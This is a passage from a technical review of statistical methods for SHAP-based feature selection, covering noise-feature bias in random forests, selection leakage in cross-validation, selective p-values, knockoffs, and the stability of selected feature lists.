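Calculating ordinary impurity on out-of-bag cases works badly. Splitting any group in two and measuring each part around its own average can't increase the variance, so even a useless split seems to help. Loecher calculated that the expected gain is $\sigma^2/N$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the outcome, so the error is greatest in small groups. This score had an AUROC of 0.28, and the $N/(N-1)$ correction raised it to 0.66.

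Larger leaves also help. In Li and colleagues' version of the test, requiring at least 100 cases per leaf instead of one raised SHAP's AUROC from 0.55 to 0.68 and that of impurity importance from 0.12 to 0.63. They also ran a more realistic test on measurements of 80 biomolecules at 3,912 regions of the fruit fly genome, generating the outcomes from five of the measurements and shuffling the rest. In that test, SHAP scored 0.82 with deep trees and 0.91 with shallow ones.

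Noise also affects attributions for other kinds of models. *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (2025) reports that SHAP rankings from neural networks moved further from the original ranking as the researchers added more noise features. Enlarging the network along with its input helped or hurt depending on the size of its hidden layers. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tests random forests and logistic regression with added noise and finds that the noise gets a larger share of the SHAP credit in the models' most uncertain predictions.

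### Why held-out cases help only partly

Calculating SHAP values on new cases doesn't change the model. A forest that uses passenger ID will also use it for new passengers, and the mean absolute SHAP value counts every change in the prediction, whether or not the change makes the prediction more accurate.

Suppose that half of a group of passengers survived and that a model uses only the ID, which moves each prediction from 50% to either 60% or 40%. For training passengers, the change always goes in the direction of what happened to them. For new passengers, it is right half the time. Three ways of scoring the ID give these results:

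| Score for the ID | Training passengers | New passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP, in percentage points | 10 | 10 |
| Mean of SHAP × outcome (1 if survived, 0 if not) | 5 | 0 |
| Reduction in logistic loss | 0.18 | −0.02 |

Mean absolute SHAP is the same for both groups. The other two scores depend on the outcome and show that the ID is useless for new passengers.

In a real forest, noise features get somewhat lower SHAP values on out-of-bag cases than on in-bag cases. Each tree moves the predictions for its in-bag cases towards their outcomes, so these changes add up over many trees. For out-of-bag cases, the changes go in random directions and partly cancel. They don't cancel completely, which is why Loecher found that separating in-bag from out-of-bag cases was "not a remedy" for the Titanic data.

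### Weighting by the outcome

Loecher's first remedy was to multiply each SHAP value by the case's outcome before averaging, as in the second row of the table. He took the idea from Li and colleagues, who had found a new formula for impurity importance. Let $f_k(x_i)$ be the total change in a tree's prediction for case $i$ at the splits on feature $k$, and $y_i$ the outcome. The impurity importance of feature $k$ is then

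$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_k(x_i)\,y_i$$

over the tree's $n$ in-bag cases. Since the changes average zero over these cases, the formula gives the covariance between the feature's contributions and the outcome. The bias arises because the same cases determine both the contributions and the covariance. Li and colleagues' solution was to calculate the covariance on out-of-bag cases instead. Its AUROC in their 50-feature test was 0.76 with deep trees, compared with 0.55 for SHAP.

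Outcome-weighted SHAP removed the passenger ID's importance on out-of-bag cases and separated the useful predictor from the others much more clearly in the 120-case simulation. Loecher showed these results only in plots and didn't report an AUROC for the method in the 50-feature test, so the size of its effect there is unknown. Out-of-bag SHAP values need not average exactly zero. Subtracting the average outcome from each $y_i$ before weighting keeps a feature from getting credit just because its SHAP values are mostly positive.

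### Shrinking unstable SHAP values

Loecher (2023), in *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests*, proposed another correction, which doesn't use the outcomes directly:

1. Split the data into two parts and train a separate forest on each.
2. Compute SHAP values for the second part with both forests. The forest trained on that part gives the in-sample values, and the other gives the out-of-sample values.
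3. For each feature, fit a line through the origin that predicts the out-of-sample values from the in-sample values.
4. Multiply the feature's in-sample values by the slope of that line.

The slope is large for a useful feature because both forests learn much the same effect, and near zero for a noise feature because they learn different chance patterns. In a simulation with 240 cases, the in-sample values explained 91% of the variance in the out-of-sample values for the one useful feature and at most 5% for the others. A version that needs less computation uses one forest and compares in-bag with out-of-bag SHAP values.

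In the 50-feature test, the shrunken scores had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.66 for ordinary SHAP. This paper reports 2,000 cases and the earlier one 1,000, yet their scores for ordinary SHAP, out-of-bag SHAP, permutation importance and impurity importance match to two decimal places. Either Loecher reused the earlier results or one of the stated sample sizes is wrong, so the comparison may not be exact.

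Shrunken SHAP values no longer add up to the prediction. Loecher restores the total by multiplying all the values for a case by the same factor. For passenger 42 in the Titanic data, ordinary SHAP ranked passenger ID as the second most important feature, while the shrunken and rescaled version gave it almost no credit.

This rescaling can produce strange explanations. Suppose the ID adds 10 points to a prediction and ticket class subtracts 2, and their slopes are 0.05 and 0.9. The shrunken values are 0.5 and −1.8, which add up to −1.3 instead of 8. Multiplying both by about −6.2 restores the total, but ticket class then seems to add about 11 points. Analysts who only need a ranking are better off leaving out this step.

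### Scoring by the loss on unseen cases

LLpowershap scores features by their effect on the model's loss on unseen cases. Madakkatel and Hyppönen also tried computing loss-based scores on training and validation data, but this worked less well. On unseen simulated data, the noise columns they added had average scores roughly 50 to 1,000 times smaller than those of informative features.

These scores are still not exactly zero, which is why LLpowershap needs noise columns for comparison. With only one noise column, the number of useless features it selected ranged from 0 to 15, so it uses five.

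Scoring features using outcomes removes one source of error but adds another. When the signal is weak, a useful feature barely reduces the model's error, and chance differences in a small sample can hide the effect. Permutation importance measures error on out-of-bag cases, yet it did no better than SHAP in Loecher's 50-feature test. Li and colleagues attributed its poor results to the weak signal and found that it improved when they strengthened the signal. Madakkatel and Hyppönen acknowledge that their simulations are easier, so their results may not carry over to data with weak effects.

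### Interval-valued SHAP

Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, proposed a correction that needs neither retraining nor extra data. It keeps the trees' splits fixed and calculates how far each SHAP value could move if a few more cases with unknown outcomes landed in the leaves. If a leaf has $N$ cases, $k$ of them positive, then adding $m$ unknown cases could put its predicted probability anywhere between

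$$\frac{k}{N+m} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{k+m}{N+m}.$$

If a leaf has two cases, both positive, two more cases could lower its prediction from 100% to 50%. In a leaf with 20 positives out of 60 cases, two more could only move the prediction from 33% to between 32% and 35%. Lucky splits tend to create small leaves, so their effects are the least certain.

A SHAP value is a weighted sum of the leaf predictions, so an algorithm can find the lowest and highest values it could take by placing the extra cases one at a time where they change it most. For forests, these intervals are approximate and may be too wide. To rank features, Zhu and colleagues take the value closest to zero in each interval and average its absolute value over the cases.

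They also ran the 50-feature test, with 2,000 cases. Their results differ considerably from Loecher's:

| Score | AUROC in Loecher | AUROC in Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SHAP | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Out-of-bag SHAP | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Shrunken SHAP | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Interval-valued SHAP | not tested | 0.83 |

Interval-valued SHAP improved on ordinary SHAP by only 0.01 in an experiment with five repetitions. Shrinking, the best method in Loecher's test, did worse than no correction. Model settings may explain much of the difference between the two tests. Loecher allowed leaves with a single case, while Zhu and colleagues' general protocol requires at least five, so the forests in Zhu's test probably overfitted less and needed less correction. Out-of-bag SHAP is the only correction that improved on ordinary SHAP in both tests.

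Zhu and colleagues warn that their score doesn't check whether an attribution holds for unseen cases. The intervals may be more useful for showing when features are too close to rank. For one patient whom a decision tree predicted not to have diabetes, the SHAP values had magnitudes of 0.137 for glucose and 0.130 for BMI. Their intervals overlapped, so the tree's data weren't enough to determine which ranked first, although both ranked clearly above age.

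### Training data or held-out data?

Some analysts deliberately compute SHAP values on training data. *OTCliM* (2024), a study that predicts optical turbulence near the ground, gives two reasons. Predictions usually match the true values more closely on the training data, and in practice the final model is often trained on all the available data, which leaves no other cases to explain.

The first reason is weak for feature selection, because part of that closer match may come from memorising the training data. The second is a real constraint, but analysts can get around it by computing SHAP values on out-of-bag cases for a forest, or on the held-out part of each cross-validation split for any model. These values describe slightly different models from the final one, but they show which features a model of that kind uses for cases it hasn't seen.

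The argument for using training data is stronger when the aim is to understand one fitted model. Loecher acknowledges that the preference for features with many values is a bias only if the analyst wants to learn about the world. It describes the forest correctly, because the forest does use those features more. An engineer who finds that a model relies on passenger ID has found a fault that a corrected score might hide. The choice of data also matters less for SHAP than for scores based on error, according to *Model Interpretation*, a chapter in the mlr3 book on machine-learning software.

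For feature selection, the case for held-out data is stronger, because the analyst wants features that will help with new cases. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) recommends separate data for training, choosing models, computing SHAP values and testing, on the grounds that SHAP values from training data inflate features the model has memorised. Comparing scores from training and held-out data is also useful because, according to scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance* documentation, features that are important only on the training data may be causing the model to overfit.

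Held-out SHAP values alone are not enough to expose a noise feature, since the passenger ID can keep its high score on new passengers. A sensible procedure is to limit the depth of the trees or require larger leaves, score the features on held-out cases with a measure that uses the outcome, and then refit without the doubtful features. Refitting is the most direct test because it shows how well the model performs without the passenger ID. The analyst then needs other cases to measure the final model's performance, because the held-out cases have already been used to choose the features.

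## Choosing features and testing the model on the same data

Keeping some cases out of every earlier step is expensive when there are only a few hundred patients. The tempting alternative is to use everyone for everything:

1. Train a model on all the patients and compute SHAP values.
2. Keep, say, the ten features with the highest mean absolute SHAP.
3. Run ten-fold cross-validation on a table that contains only those ten columns, and report the average score.

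In step 3, each model predicts patients outside its own training data, but those patients also helped to choose the columns. If a useless feature happened to have higher values among the ill patients in the whole sample, it probably had higher values among the ill patients in each test fold too, so it seems to predict illness. This is selection leakage, and it makes a model look better than it will be on new patients.

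### A hundred columns of noise

The classic demonstration comes from the section "The Wrong and Right Way to Do Cross-validation" in *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (2009), a textbook by Hastie and colleagues. *Structural neuroimaging as clinical predictor* (2018), a review of brain-scan studies, refers readers to that section. The example has 50 patients, half of them ill, and 5,000 features that are all random numbers. The analyst keeps the 100 features most strongly related to the illness. Because the features are random, any model will misclassify about half of all new patients.

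The size of chance differences between the groups explains why cross-validation gives a different answer. If each feature is measured in standard deviations, the averages for the 25 ill patients and the 25 healthy ones typically differ by about 0.28 on a random feature. The 100 largest of 5,000 such differences all exceed about 0.66, and they average 0.75.

Each patient's score is the sum of the 100 features, with a minus sign for those that are lower on average in the ill patients. The average score is about 75 points higher in the ill patients than in the healthy ones, and the standard deviation within each group is about 10. A cut-off halfway between the two averages is nearly four standard deviations from each, so it misclassifies fewer than one patient in a thousand.

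Cross-validation doesn't reveal the problem if the analyst has already chosen the features using all 50 patients. Even when the analyst leaves out five patients and recalculates the signs and the cut-off from the other 45, the 100 features still separate the five, because their data were used to choose those features. The estimated error stays close to zero, but the error for new patients is 50%, because their values for the same features are fresh random numbers. If the analyst instead chooses 100 features again from each group of 45 patients, the estimated error averages 50%, which matches the error for new patients.

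According to *Which Leakage Types Matter* (2026), Ambroise and McLachlan demonstrated this problem in gene-expression studies in 2002. Those studies often measured thousands of genes in a few dozen patients, much like the example above. In 2006, Varma and Simon showed that choosing a model's settings by cross-validation and then reporting the same cross-validation score also gives an optimistic result.

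### How much the leak adds in real data

No published study seems to have measured the size of the bias for SHAP selection itself. The best evidence comes from other selection methods.

Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, compared leaky and clean versions of the same analysis on eight small datasets, adding 150 to 300 columns of noise to each and keeping the 25 features that scored highest on the F-test. Choosing the features before splitting off the test cases raised the AUROC by 0.019 on average (95% interval 0.006 to 0.034). The increase was about 0.025 for logistic regression and nearest-neighbour models but only 0.007 for random forests, perhaps because forests can ignore many of the useless features selected. The largest increases, about 0.05, were in datasets of 150 and 250 cases.

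Using the test cases to calculate each column's mean and standard deviation made practically no difference to the AUROC. Sharma concludes that the worst leaks come from using the test cases' outcomes or putting test cases into the training data, but cites work by Moscovich and Rosset showing that preparation steps that ignore the outcomes can sometimes bias the results too.

The SHAP formula doesn't use outcomes, but the model it explains has trained on them, so a ranking from a model trained on all the data leaks the test outcomes. The leak is probably much smaller if the analyst trains the model on the training cases alone and uses the test cases only to compute SHAP values, because mean absolute SHAP then uses the test cases' features but not their outcomes. A loss-based score such as LLpowershap's needs the outcomes of the cases it explains, so computing it on the test cases still leaks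 their outcomes. Flexible models probably leak more, because they give more credit to noise features that fit the training data by chance.

Real studies that have compared selecting features inside and outside cross-validation report biases ranging from negligible to large enough to change the conclusion. *Integrative Transcriptomics and Machine Learning Nominate IL15- and PPP2R1A-Centered Programs in PTSD* used gene expression to identify people with post-traumatic stress disorder. The original analysis gave an average AUROC of 0.853. Cross-validation with the 29 genes already chosen lowered it to 0.690, and selecting the genes again within each training set lowered it to 0.593, not far above chance. Two genes were still selected in at least 24 of the 25 outer folds, so a feature can be selected almost every time even when the model predicts poorly.

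In *Urinary extracellular vesicle microRNA profiles and prostate cancer biopsy outcome*, the researchers deliberately leaked test data into feature selection. With 465 records, selecting features using all the outcomes raised the AUROC by about 0.041. The average AUROC without leakage was 0.707.

The bias was much smaller in *Smoking-Stratified Signal Decomposition and Feature Selection for Never-Smoker Cancer Classification*, a study of blood chemicals in lung and breast cancer. A panel of 19 metabolites had an AUROC of 0.910 with leaky selection and 0.901 with clean selection. The researchers regard the difference as small, and it is small as an error in the AUROC. But a model with no selection step scored 0.895, so leakage accounts for 0.009 of the apparent 0.015 gain from selection, leaving a gain of 0.006.

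### Partial fixes in SHAP studies

Studies that select features by SHAP sometimes prevent only part of the leakage. *Multi-Platform Transcriptomic Classification of LUAD Driver Mutation Subtypes via Heterogeneous Ensemble Learning* sorts lung cancers by the mutation that drives them. The researchers ranked genes by SHAP using only the training part of the first cross-validation fold "to prevent data leakage", then used the top 500 genes in every fold. This protects the first fold, but its training part contains every patient that the later folds test on, so those folds' scores are still open to leakage. The study's separate external cohort was not used in the selection, so it doesn't have this problem.

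A study of children's respiratory disease, *A leakage-controlled and SHAP driven machine learning framework*, set aside 20% of the records before ranking 1,092 features by SHAP. The researchers then used the top 100 features in every cross-validation fold of the remaining 80%. Because the ranking had already used the records in each validation fold, the cross-validation scores are affected by leakage, though the 20% test set is not. This leakage can still do harm because researchers often use cross-validation to choose between types of model. In Sharma's benchmark, leakage helped logistic regression about three times as much as random forests, which could be enough to lead researchers to choose the wrong model.

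### Nested cross-validation with SHAP inside

The remedy is to treat the SHAP ranking as part of training and repeat it whenever the training data change. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) applies the same rule to every choice that depends on the data, including the type of model. For SHAP selection, nested cross-validation works as follows:

1. Divide the patients into five outer parts and set one part aside.
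2. Divide the remaining patients into five inner parts. For each inner part, train a model on the other four, rank the features by SHAP, retrain on the top 5, top 10, top 15 and so on, and score each of these shorter models on the inner part.
3. Choose the list length with the best average score.
4. Train on all the patients outside the outer part, rank the features again, keep the chosen number and retrain.
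5. Score this model once on the outer part.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 with each of the other outer parts and average the five scores.
7. To build the model for actual use, run steps 2 to 4 on all the patients.

At each stage, the SHAP values have to come from patients in that stage's training data. In a random forest, these patients can be each tree's out-of-bag cases.

With ten list lengths, the whole procedure trains 342 models. Trying 15 model settings for each list raises the number to about 4,500, which takes 75 minutes at one second per model, plus the time to compute the SHAP values. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) describes a faster method that selects features once for each outer part, before the search for model settings. The outer test patients play no part in the selection, so it does not inflate the outer scores. But the inner scores become too high because the inner test patients helped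 to choose the features, and this may lead to worse settings.

Small studies are usually limited more by the number of patients than by computing time. Kucukakcali, Akbulut and Sarici (2026), in *Comparison of Internal Validation Strategies for Estimating Machine Learning Model Performance*, predicted one-year deaths among 165 liver cancer patients, 63 of whom died. They used SHAP only to interpret the models. Their random forest had an AUROC of 0.892 on a single split with 33 test patients, but 0.788 in nested cross-validation. The gap is probably due to luck, since 33 patients include only about 13 deaths, and the average over six different splits was 0.792. Leakage doesn't explain it, because they fitted every step on training data in both analyses.

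Nested cross-validation reduces this kind of luck by testing on all 165 patients in turn, but its outer training sets have only 132 patients and its inner ones about 106, with roughly 40 deaths. A SHAP ranking from 106 patients is noisier than one from 165, so the procedure may score somewhat lower than it would with all the data.

All of one person's records also have to be on the same side of the split. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, note that 600 recordings of brain activity from 30 people amount to only 30 independent cases if the model is meant for new people. When one person's recordings fall on both sides of a split, a SHAP ranking can favour features that identify the person, and the model will score higher in nested cross-validation for using them.

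### A score for the procedure or for one list

Nested cross-validation produces a different model, and possibly a different list of features, for each outer part. Its average score measures how well the whole procedure of ranking, selecting and training performs, not how well the final list from step 7 performs, which nobody has tested. *An open-source, configurable machine learning pipeline for predicting blood culture outcomes* makes this point about software that selects features with Boruta in every fold and then once more on all the data.

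For many purposes it is enough to test the procedure, because the final model comes from the same procedure with slightly more data. But a health service about to print a ten-question form needs to know how well those ten questions work, so it must test them on patients whose data weren't used to choose them.

A four-way split into training, validation, explanation and test data does test one specific list. It can work like this:

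1. Train the full model on the training data, using the validation data to decide when to stop.
2. Compute SHAP values on the explanation data and rank the features.
3. Retrain on lists of different lengths and choose between them on the validation data.
4. Score the chosen model once on the test data.

A four-way split needs little computing but many patients. If we divide the 165 liver cancer patients into sets of 50%, 15%, 15% and 20%, the explanation set has about 25 people, of whom roughly ten died. A SHAP average over 25 people depends heavily on which patients are included, and the validation set is just as small. With tens of thousands of cases, as in credit scoring, the four-way split is the simpler choice.

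### Why ordinary p-values fail after selection

Some researchers test whether each chosen feature is truly related to the outcome and report a p-value. An ordinary p-value is misleading if it comes from the same data used to choose the features, as in shap-select. It is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the feature is unrelated to the outcome, and it doesn't account for the features having been chosen because their results were extreme.

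In the noise example, the 100 selected features are the top 2% of 5,000, so each has an ordinary p-value below about 0.02 and looks significant, even though none has a real relationship with the outcome.

Choosing features and testing them on the same data produces extra false positives even when there are few candidates. Suppose ten useless features each have an independent 5% chance of passing a test. If the analyst keeps the two with the best results, the better one passes 40% of the time and the other 9% of the time. An analyst who then tests one of the two at random on the same data will declare a useless feature significant about 24% of the time.

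Selective inference methods correct p-values for the way the data chose the hypothesis. They compare the result only with datasets that would have led to the same selection. Suppose a feature's test statistic is the absolute value of a standard normal variable when the feature has no effect, and the feature is selected only if the statistic is at least 1.8. The observed value is 2.2. The ordinary p-value is the chance of exceeding 2.2, which is 0.028. But only values above 1.8 could have led to this test, and they have probability 0.072. The selective p-value is 0.028 divided by 0.072, or 0.39, so there is little evidence that the feature matters.

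### The truncated chi test

Shida and colleagues applied selective inference to a Shapley ranking. For every subset of the features, they fit a smooth regression and measure how much the training loss falls when they add feature $j$. The loss includes a penalty on large coefficients. The score of feature $j$ is the Shapley-weighted average of these reductions, and they keep the $k$ features with the highest scores. They choose the strength of the penalty by cross-validation on the same data, so selective inference has to correct for this choice too.

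The test treats the outcomes of all the cases as one long list of numbers, $y$. It works in four steps:

1. Split $y$ into the part that feature $j$ could help to explain, given the regression's building blocks, and the rest. Let $r$ be the length of the first part, measured in units of the noise's standard deviation.
2. Hold the rest of $y$ and the direction of the first part fixed, and let only $r$ vary.
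3. Find all the values of $r$ for which the procedure would have chosen the same features and the same penalty. Call this set $\mathcal{Z}$.
4. Compare the observed length, $r_{\text{obs}}$, with the other values in $\mathcal{Z}$.

If feature $j$ is useless and nobody has selected anything, $r$ follows a chi distribution, which describes the length of a vector of independent standard normal numbers. Selection cuts out the values outside $\mathcal{Z}$. With $f$ as the chi density, the selective p-value is

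$$p_j = \frac{\int_{\mathcal{Z} \cap [r_{\text{obs}}, \infty)} f(t)\,dt}{\int_{\mathcal{Z}} f(t)\,dt}.$$

With ten features, two of them selected and 17 candidate penalties, step 3 comes down to solving 32 quadratic inequalities in $r$.

Shida and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with ten features and samples of 20, 40 and 60 cases. They kept the top two features, tested one of them at random, and repeated this 10,000 times for each setting. When every feature was useless, these were the shares of tests that wrongly came out significant at the 5% level:

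| Test | False positives |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chi test | 14.0% to 26.1% |
| Selective test | 4.6% to 5.2% |
| Bonferroni correction | at most 0.04% |

The result for the ordinary test is close to the 24% calculated above. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests the analyst might have run, here 1,530. It controls false positives but misses many real effects. On samples of 40 cases from eight real datasets, between 18% and 96% of the tested features were significant with the selective test, compared with between 1% and 71% with Bonferroni. The selective test's advantage can disappear when the effects are strong, and with 60 cases Bonferroni was slightly ahead on two of the datasets. A plausible reason is that the selective test discards information by holding most of $y$ fixed.

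The method's guarantee requires normally distributed noise with a known variance, which real studies rarely have. The computation covers every subset of the other features, so with 30 features it involves more than 500 million subsets for each one. The method also applies to only one selected feature at a time. Researchers need a further correction if they report several discoveries, or if they test a feature because it ranked first, since that choice also depends on the data.

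The test's most important limit for SHAP users is that it doesn't cover features ranked by mean absolute SHAP, because its score is a reduction in training loss. Shida and colleagues mention an earlier attempt by Kim and colleagues, who selected features by SHAP and then tested them in a linear model as if the selection had been fixed in advance. The revised version of that work no longer offers a finite-sample guarantee that accounts for the selection.

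### Splitting the sample

A simpler solution is to choose the features on one half of the data and test them on the other. The second half had no influence on the choice, so ordinary p-values are valid again, whatever model or attribution score produced the list. Spadaccini, Fokkema and van de Wiel (2025), in *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data*, discuss health studies that select features with machine learning and then test them with linear regression. They warn that the uncertainty estimates can be too optimistic unless the two steps use separate data. They add that the linear regression tests only straight-line effects, so it may not confirm a feature that the machine-learning model used in another way.

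Splitting the data reduces statistical power. Halving the sample makes standard errors about 40% larger, so a test that would detect an effect 80% of the time with all the data detects it only about half the time. The ranking also becomes less reliable, because it uses only half the data. Shida and colleagues compared their test only with the ordinary test and Bonferroni in these simulations, so it is unclear how much it improves on splitting. For someone with a SHAP ranking from boosted trees and a reasonably large dataset, splitting is the most practical of the available methods, because it makes no assumptions about how the model works.

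### Knockoffs

Knockoffs, which Rina Barber and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2015, use all the data for both selection and error control. The analyst creates an artificial copy of each feature that has the same correlations with the other features as the original but carries no extra information about the outcome. A model then trains on originals and copies together. For each feature, $W_j$ is the importance of the original minus the importance of its copy. A useless feature is equally likely to beat its copy or lose to it, so the number of large negative differences estimates how many of the large positive ones are false. The analyst picks the smallest threshold $t$ for which

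$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

and keeps the features with $W_j \ge t$. On average, the share of false discoveries in the list is then at most $q$.

The importance score can be mean absolute SHAP, since the argument only requires that originals and copies be treated the same way. Boruta's shuffled copies are similar but lose their correlations with the other features, so they don't give the same guarantee. Knockoffs require a good model of how all the features vary together, which is hard to get with few cases and many features. Also, because of the 1 in the formula, a list with at most 10% false discoveries must contain at least ten features, so knockoffs would be no use for choosing two features out of ten.

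### Confidence intervals for mean absolute SHAP

A confidence interval gives a range for how much a feature matters, whereas a p-value addresses only whether it matters at all. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) derive such intervals for mean absolute SHAP in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*. The intervals are for the interventional score that an analyst would get from the true relationship between features and outcome, which the score of one fitted model only estimates.

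Averaging the absolute SHAP values of a fitted model gives a biased estimate of a feature's importance. If a feature is useless but the model's errors give it SHAP values that scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01, the average absolute value is 0.008, even when averaged over a larger sample. Reducing this bias requires a more accurate model, and flexible models improve too slowly for ordinary confidence intervals to be valid. Whitehouse and colleagues therefore add two terms to the average, which correct for errors in the estimated SHAP values and in the fitted model. They estimate these quantities on separate data. The absolute value's sharp corner at zero causes a further problem, so they replace $|x|$ with the smooth curve $|x|\tanh(\beta|x|)$, where $\beta$ grows with the sample size so that the difference vanishes.

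The theory is weakest for useless features, which matter most for selection. When a feature's true SHAP value is zero for everyone, the estimate no longer follows a normal distribution. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest setting a minimum for the estimated variance. The resulting interval is valid but can be wider than necessary, and its width depends on the minimum the analyst picks.

Correlated features are also a problem. SHAP creates combinations of feature values by mixing patients, and the theory assumes that these combinations are not too rare among real patients. Whitehouse and colleagues call this condition mild, but two features with a joint normal distribution meet it only if their correlation is below 0.5, as one can check by integration. BMI and weight, with a correlation of 0.9, would be far from meeting it. Real measurements have upper and lower limits, so they may formally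 meet the condition, but rare combinations would still make the estimates unstable.

Williamson and Feng earlier gave confidence intervals for a feature's Shapley share of predictive performance, such as explained variance or classification accuracy. Like the intervals for mean absolute SHAP, these assume that the researcher chose the feature in advance. If the researcher uses the data to pick the top five features, those features' scores will tend to be too high, so the researcher should calculate the intervals on a separate sample.

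### RuleSHAP and single predictions

Spadaccini and colleagues developed RuleSHAP, a method that gives an interval for each person's SHAP values. They object that most existing measures of SHAP uncertainty treat the fitted model as fixed, and so don't account for how much it would change with different data.

RuleSHAP fits a regression on the features plus many yes-or-no rules taken from a random forest, such as "over 50 and BMI above 30". The fit is Bayesian, so it produces many plausible models instead of one. RuleSHAP computes SHAP values for each model, and the range containing the middle 95% of these values is the credible interval.

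Fitting a regression to a forest's rules on the same cases used to grow the forest creates a form of selection leakage inside the model. Each tree has already fitted about 63% of those cases, so its rules look more convincing than they should. RuleSHAP reduces this effect by growing the trees on artificial outcomes drawn at random around an initial forest's predictions.

In simulations with ten features and 500 to 3,000 cases, RuleSHAP found more of the real features significant, and fewer of the noise features, than two other Bayesian methods did. In data on 10,000 people from a Dutch health study, it found no significant effect of four added noise features on blood pressure or cholesterol. With small samples, it missed a purely curved effect, because only its rules can represent such an effect and the method is conservative about using them. Its intervals describe the RuleSHAP model, so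 a researcher who selects features with a boosted-tree model can't apply them to that model's ranking.

### What counts as zero

These methods disagree about redundant features even with unlimited data. Suppose an outcome depends on BMI alone, and weight is in the dataset because it correlates with BMI:

| Method | A feature counts as useless if | Is weight useless? |
|---|---|---|
| Selective test on loss reduction | it improves the fit in no combination with the other selected features | No |
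| Interval for a Shapley share of performance | it adds nothing to any group of features | No |
| Knockoffs | it adds nothing once all the other features are known | Yes |
| Interval for mean absolute SHAP | the true relationship doesn't involve it | Yes |

A test that counts weight as useful may suit a geneticist looking for every gene associated with a disease, but a clinic that wants to stop measuring things it doesn't need should use one that counts weight as useless. The selective test can also fail to separate correlated features. Shida and colleagues show that when two selected features overlap, the test can use the same null hypothesis for both, even though their scores differ. A significant result for weight might then mean only that BMI, weight or both are related to the outcome.

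## Why the selected features change from one run to the next

Nested cross-validation produces a separate list of features for each outer fold, and these lists often differ. For example, Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, used a leukaemia dataset with 72 patients and 7,129 gene measurements. They split the patients into training and test sets in three different ways, trained boosted trees each time and ranked the genes by SHAP. All three models classified every test patient correctly, but the top three genes changed with the split.

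A feature ranking can change from one run to the next because of differences in the sample of patients, the random seed or model settings used in training, or the background data that fill in absent features. It can also change when software estimates SHAP values from a sample of feature subsets and draws different subsets each time. Finding the cause is useful because more computing can reduce all of these sources of variation except the first, which takes more patients.

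### Measuring agreement

Selection stability is how far the chosen features agree when something in the procedure changes. The simplest measure is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features two lists share by the number that appear in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose three runs select these features:

- Run 1: age, thirst, BMI
- Run 2: age, thirst, weight
- Run 3: age, weight, family history

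Runs 1 and 2 share two features out of four, so their index is 0.5. The index for runs 2 and 3 is also 0.5. Runs 1 and 3 share only age, one feature out of five, so their index is 0.2. The procedure's stability is the average over all pairs, 0.4.

The Jaccard index depends on where the analyst cuts the list. Spearman's rank correlation compares whole rankings instead. If there are $p$ features and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of feature $i$, it is

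$$\rho_S = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{p(p^2-1)}.$$

*A comparative study on feature selection for a risk prediction model* (2024), on colorectal cancer, compares rankings with Spearman's correlation and top-$k$ lists with the Jaccard index. The two measures can give very different results for the same pair of rankings. If two rankings of ten features differ only by a swap of the third and fourth, Spearman's correlation is 0.988, but the Jaccard index of the top three is 0.5.

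Lists also overlap by chance, especially when they include most of the features. *Stabilizing Sparse Cox Model using Clinical Structures in Electronic Medical Records* (2014) therefore adds a consistency index, which is 0 for the overlap expected from random lists and 1 for identical ones. For two lists of $k$ features with $r$ in common, it is

$$I = \frac{rp - k^2}{k(p-k)}.$$

In the Rwandan diabetes study, which had 16 features, the top ten by SHAP and the top ten by the network's weights shared eight. Their Jaccard index is 0.67, but two random lists of ten would share 6.25 features on average, so the consistency index, which corrects for chance overlap, is only 0.47. With the same overlap between lists drawn from 7,129 genes, the Jaccard index would still be 0.67, but the consistency index would be 0.80.

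### A different sample of patients

Researchers usually simulate a new sample by bootstrapping. They draw as many patients as the dataset contains, with replacement, so each bootstrap sample includes about 63% of the patients, some more than once.

Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions*, took 100 bootstrap samples from each of four simulated datasets and let each method pick as many features as truly mattered. They compared mean absolute SHAP, SAGE and Shapley effects, which apply the Shapley formula to a model's output across the whole dataset. They used a stability measure that equals the average consistency index when all lists have the same length, and called scores below 0.40 poor and above 0.75 excellent. These are the results for boosted trees, where the column headings give the number of cases with the rarer outcome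 for each feature:

| Score | 100 cases per feature | 200 cases per feature |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| SAGE | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Shapley effects | 0.73 | 0.83 |

With 100 cases per feature, the methods found the six correct features occasionally at best. With 200, SAGE and Shapley effects found them most of the time, but SHAP rarely did. The models' AUROC was 1.0 throughout, so it could not be used to detect when the selected features were wrong.

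Logistic regression needed far less data. Shapley effects scored 0.81 with 5 cases per feature and 0.85 with 18, while SAGE scored 0.74 and 0.82 at the same sizes. Four simulated datasets can't establish a general threshold, but 200 cases per feature is far more than most medical studies have. The liver cancer study described earlier had 63 deaths, which would be about six per feature in a ten-feature model.

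RoSHAP uses the bootstrap to improve the ranking as well as to measure its stability. For each bootstrap sample, Xiang and colleagues retrain the model, compute SHAP values on the patients left out of the sample, and add up each feature's absolute values. They then combine a feature's scores from all the samples:

$$\text{RoSHAP}_j = (1 - P_{0j})\,\frac{m_j^2}{s_j}.$$

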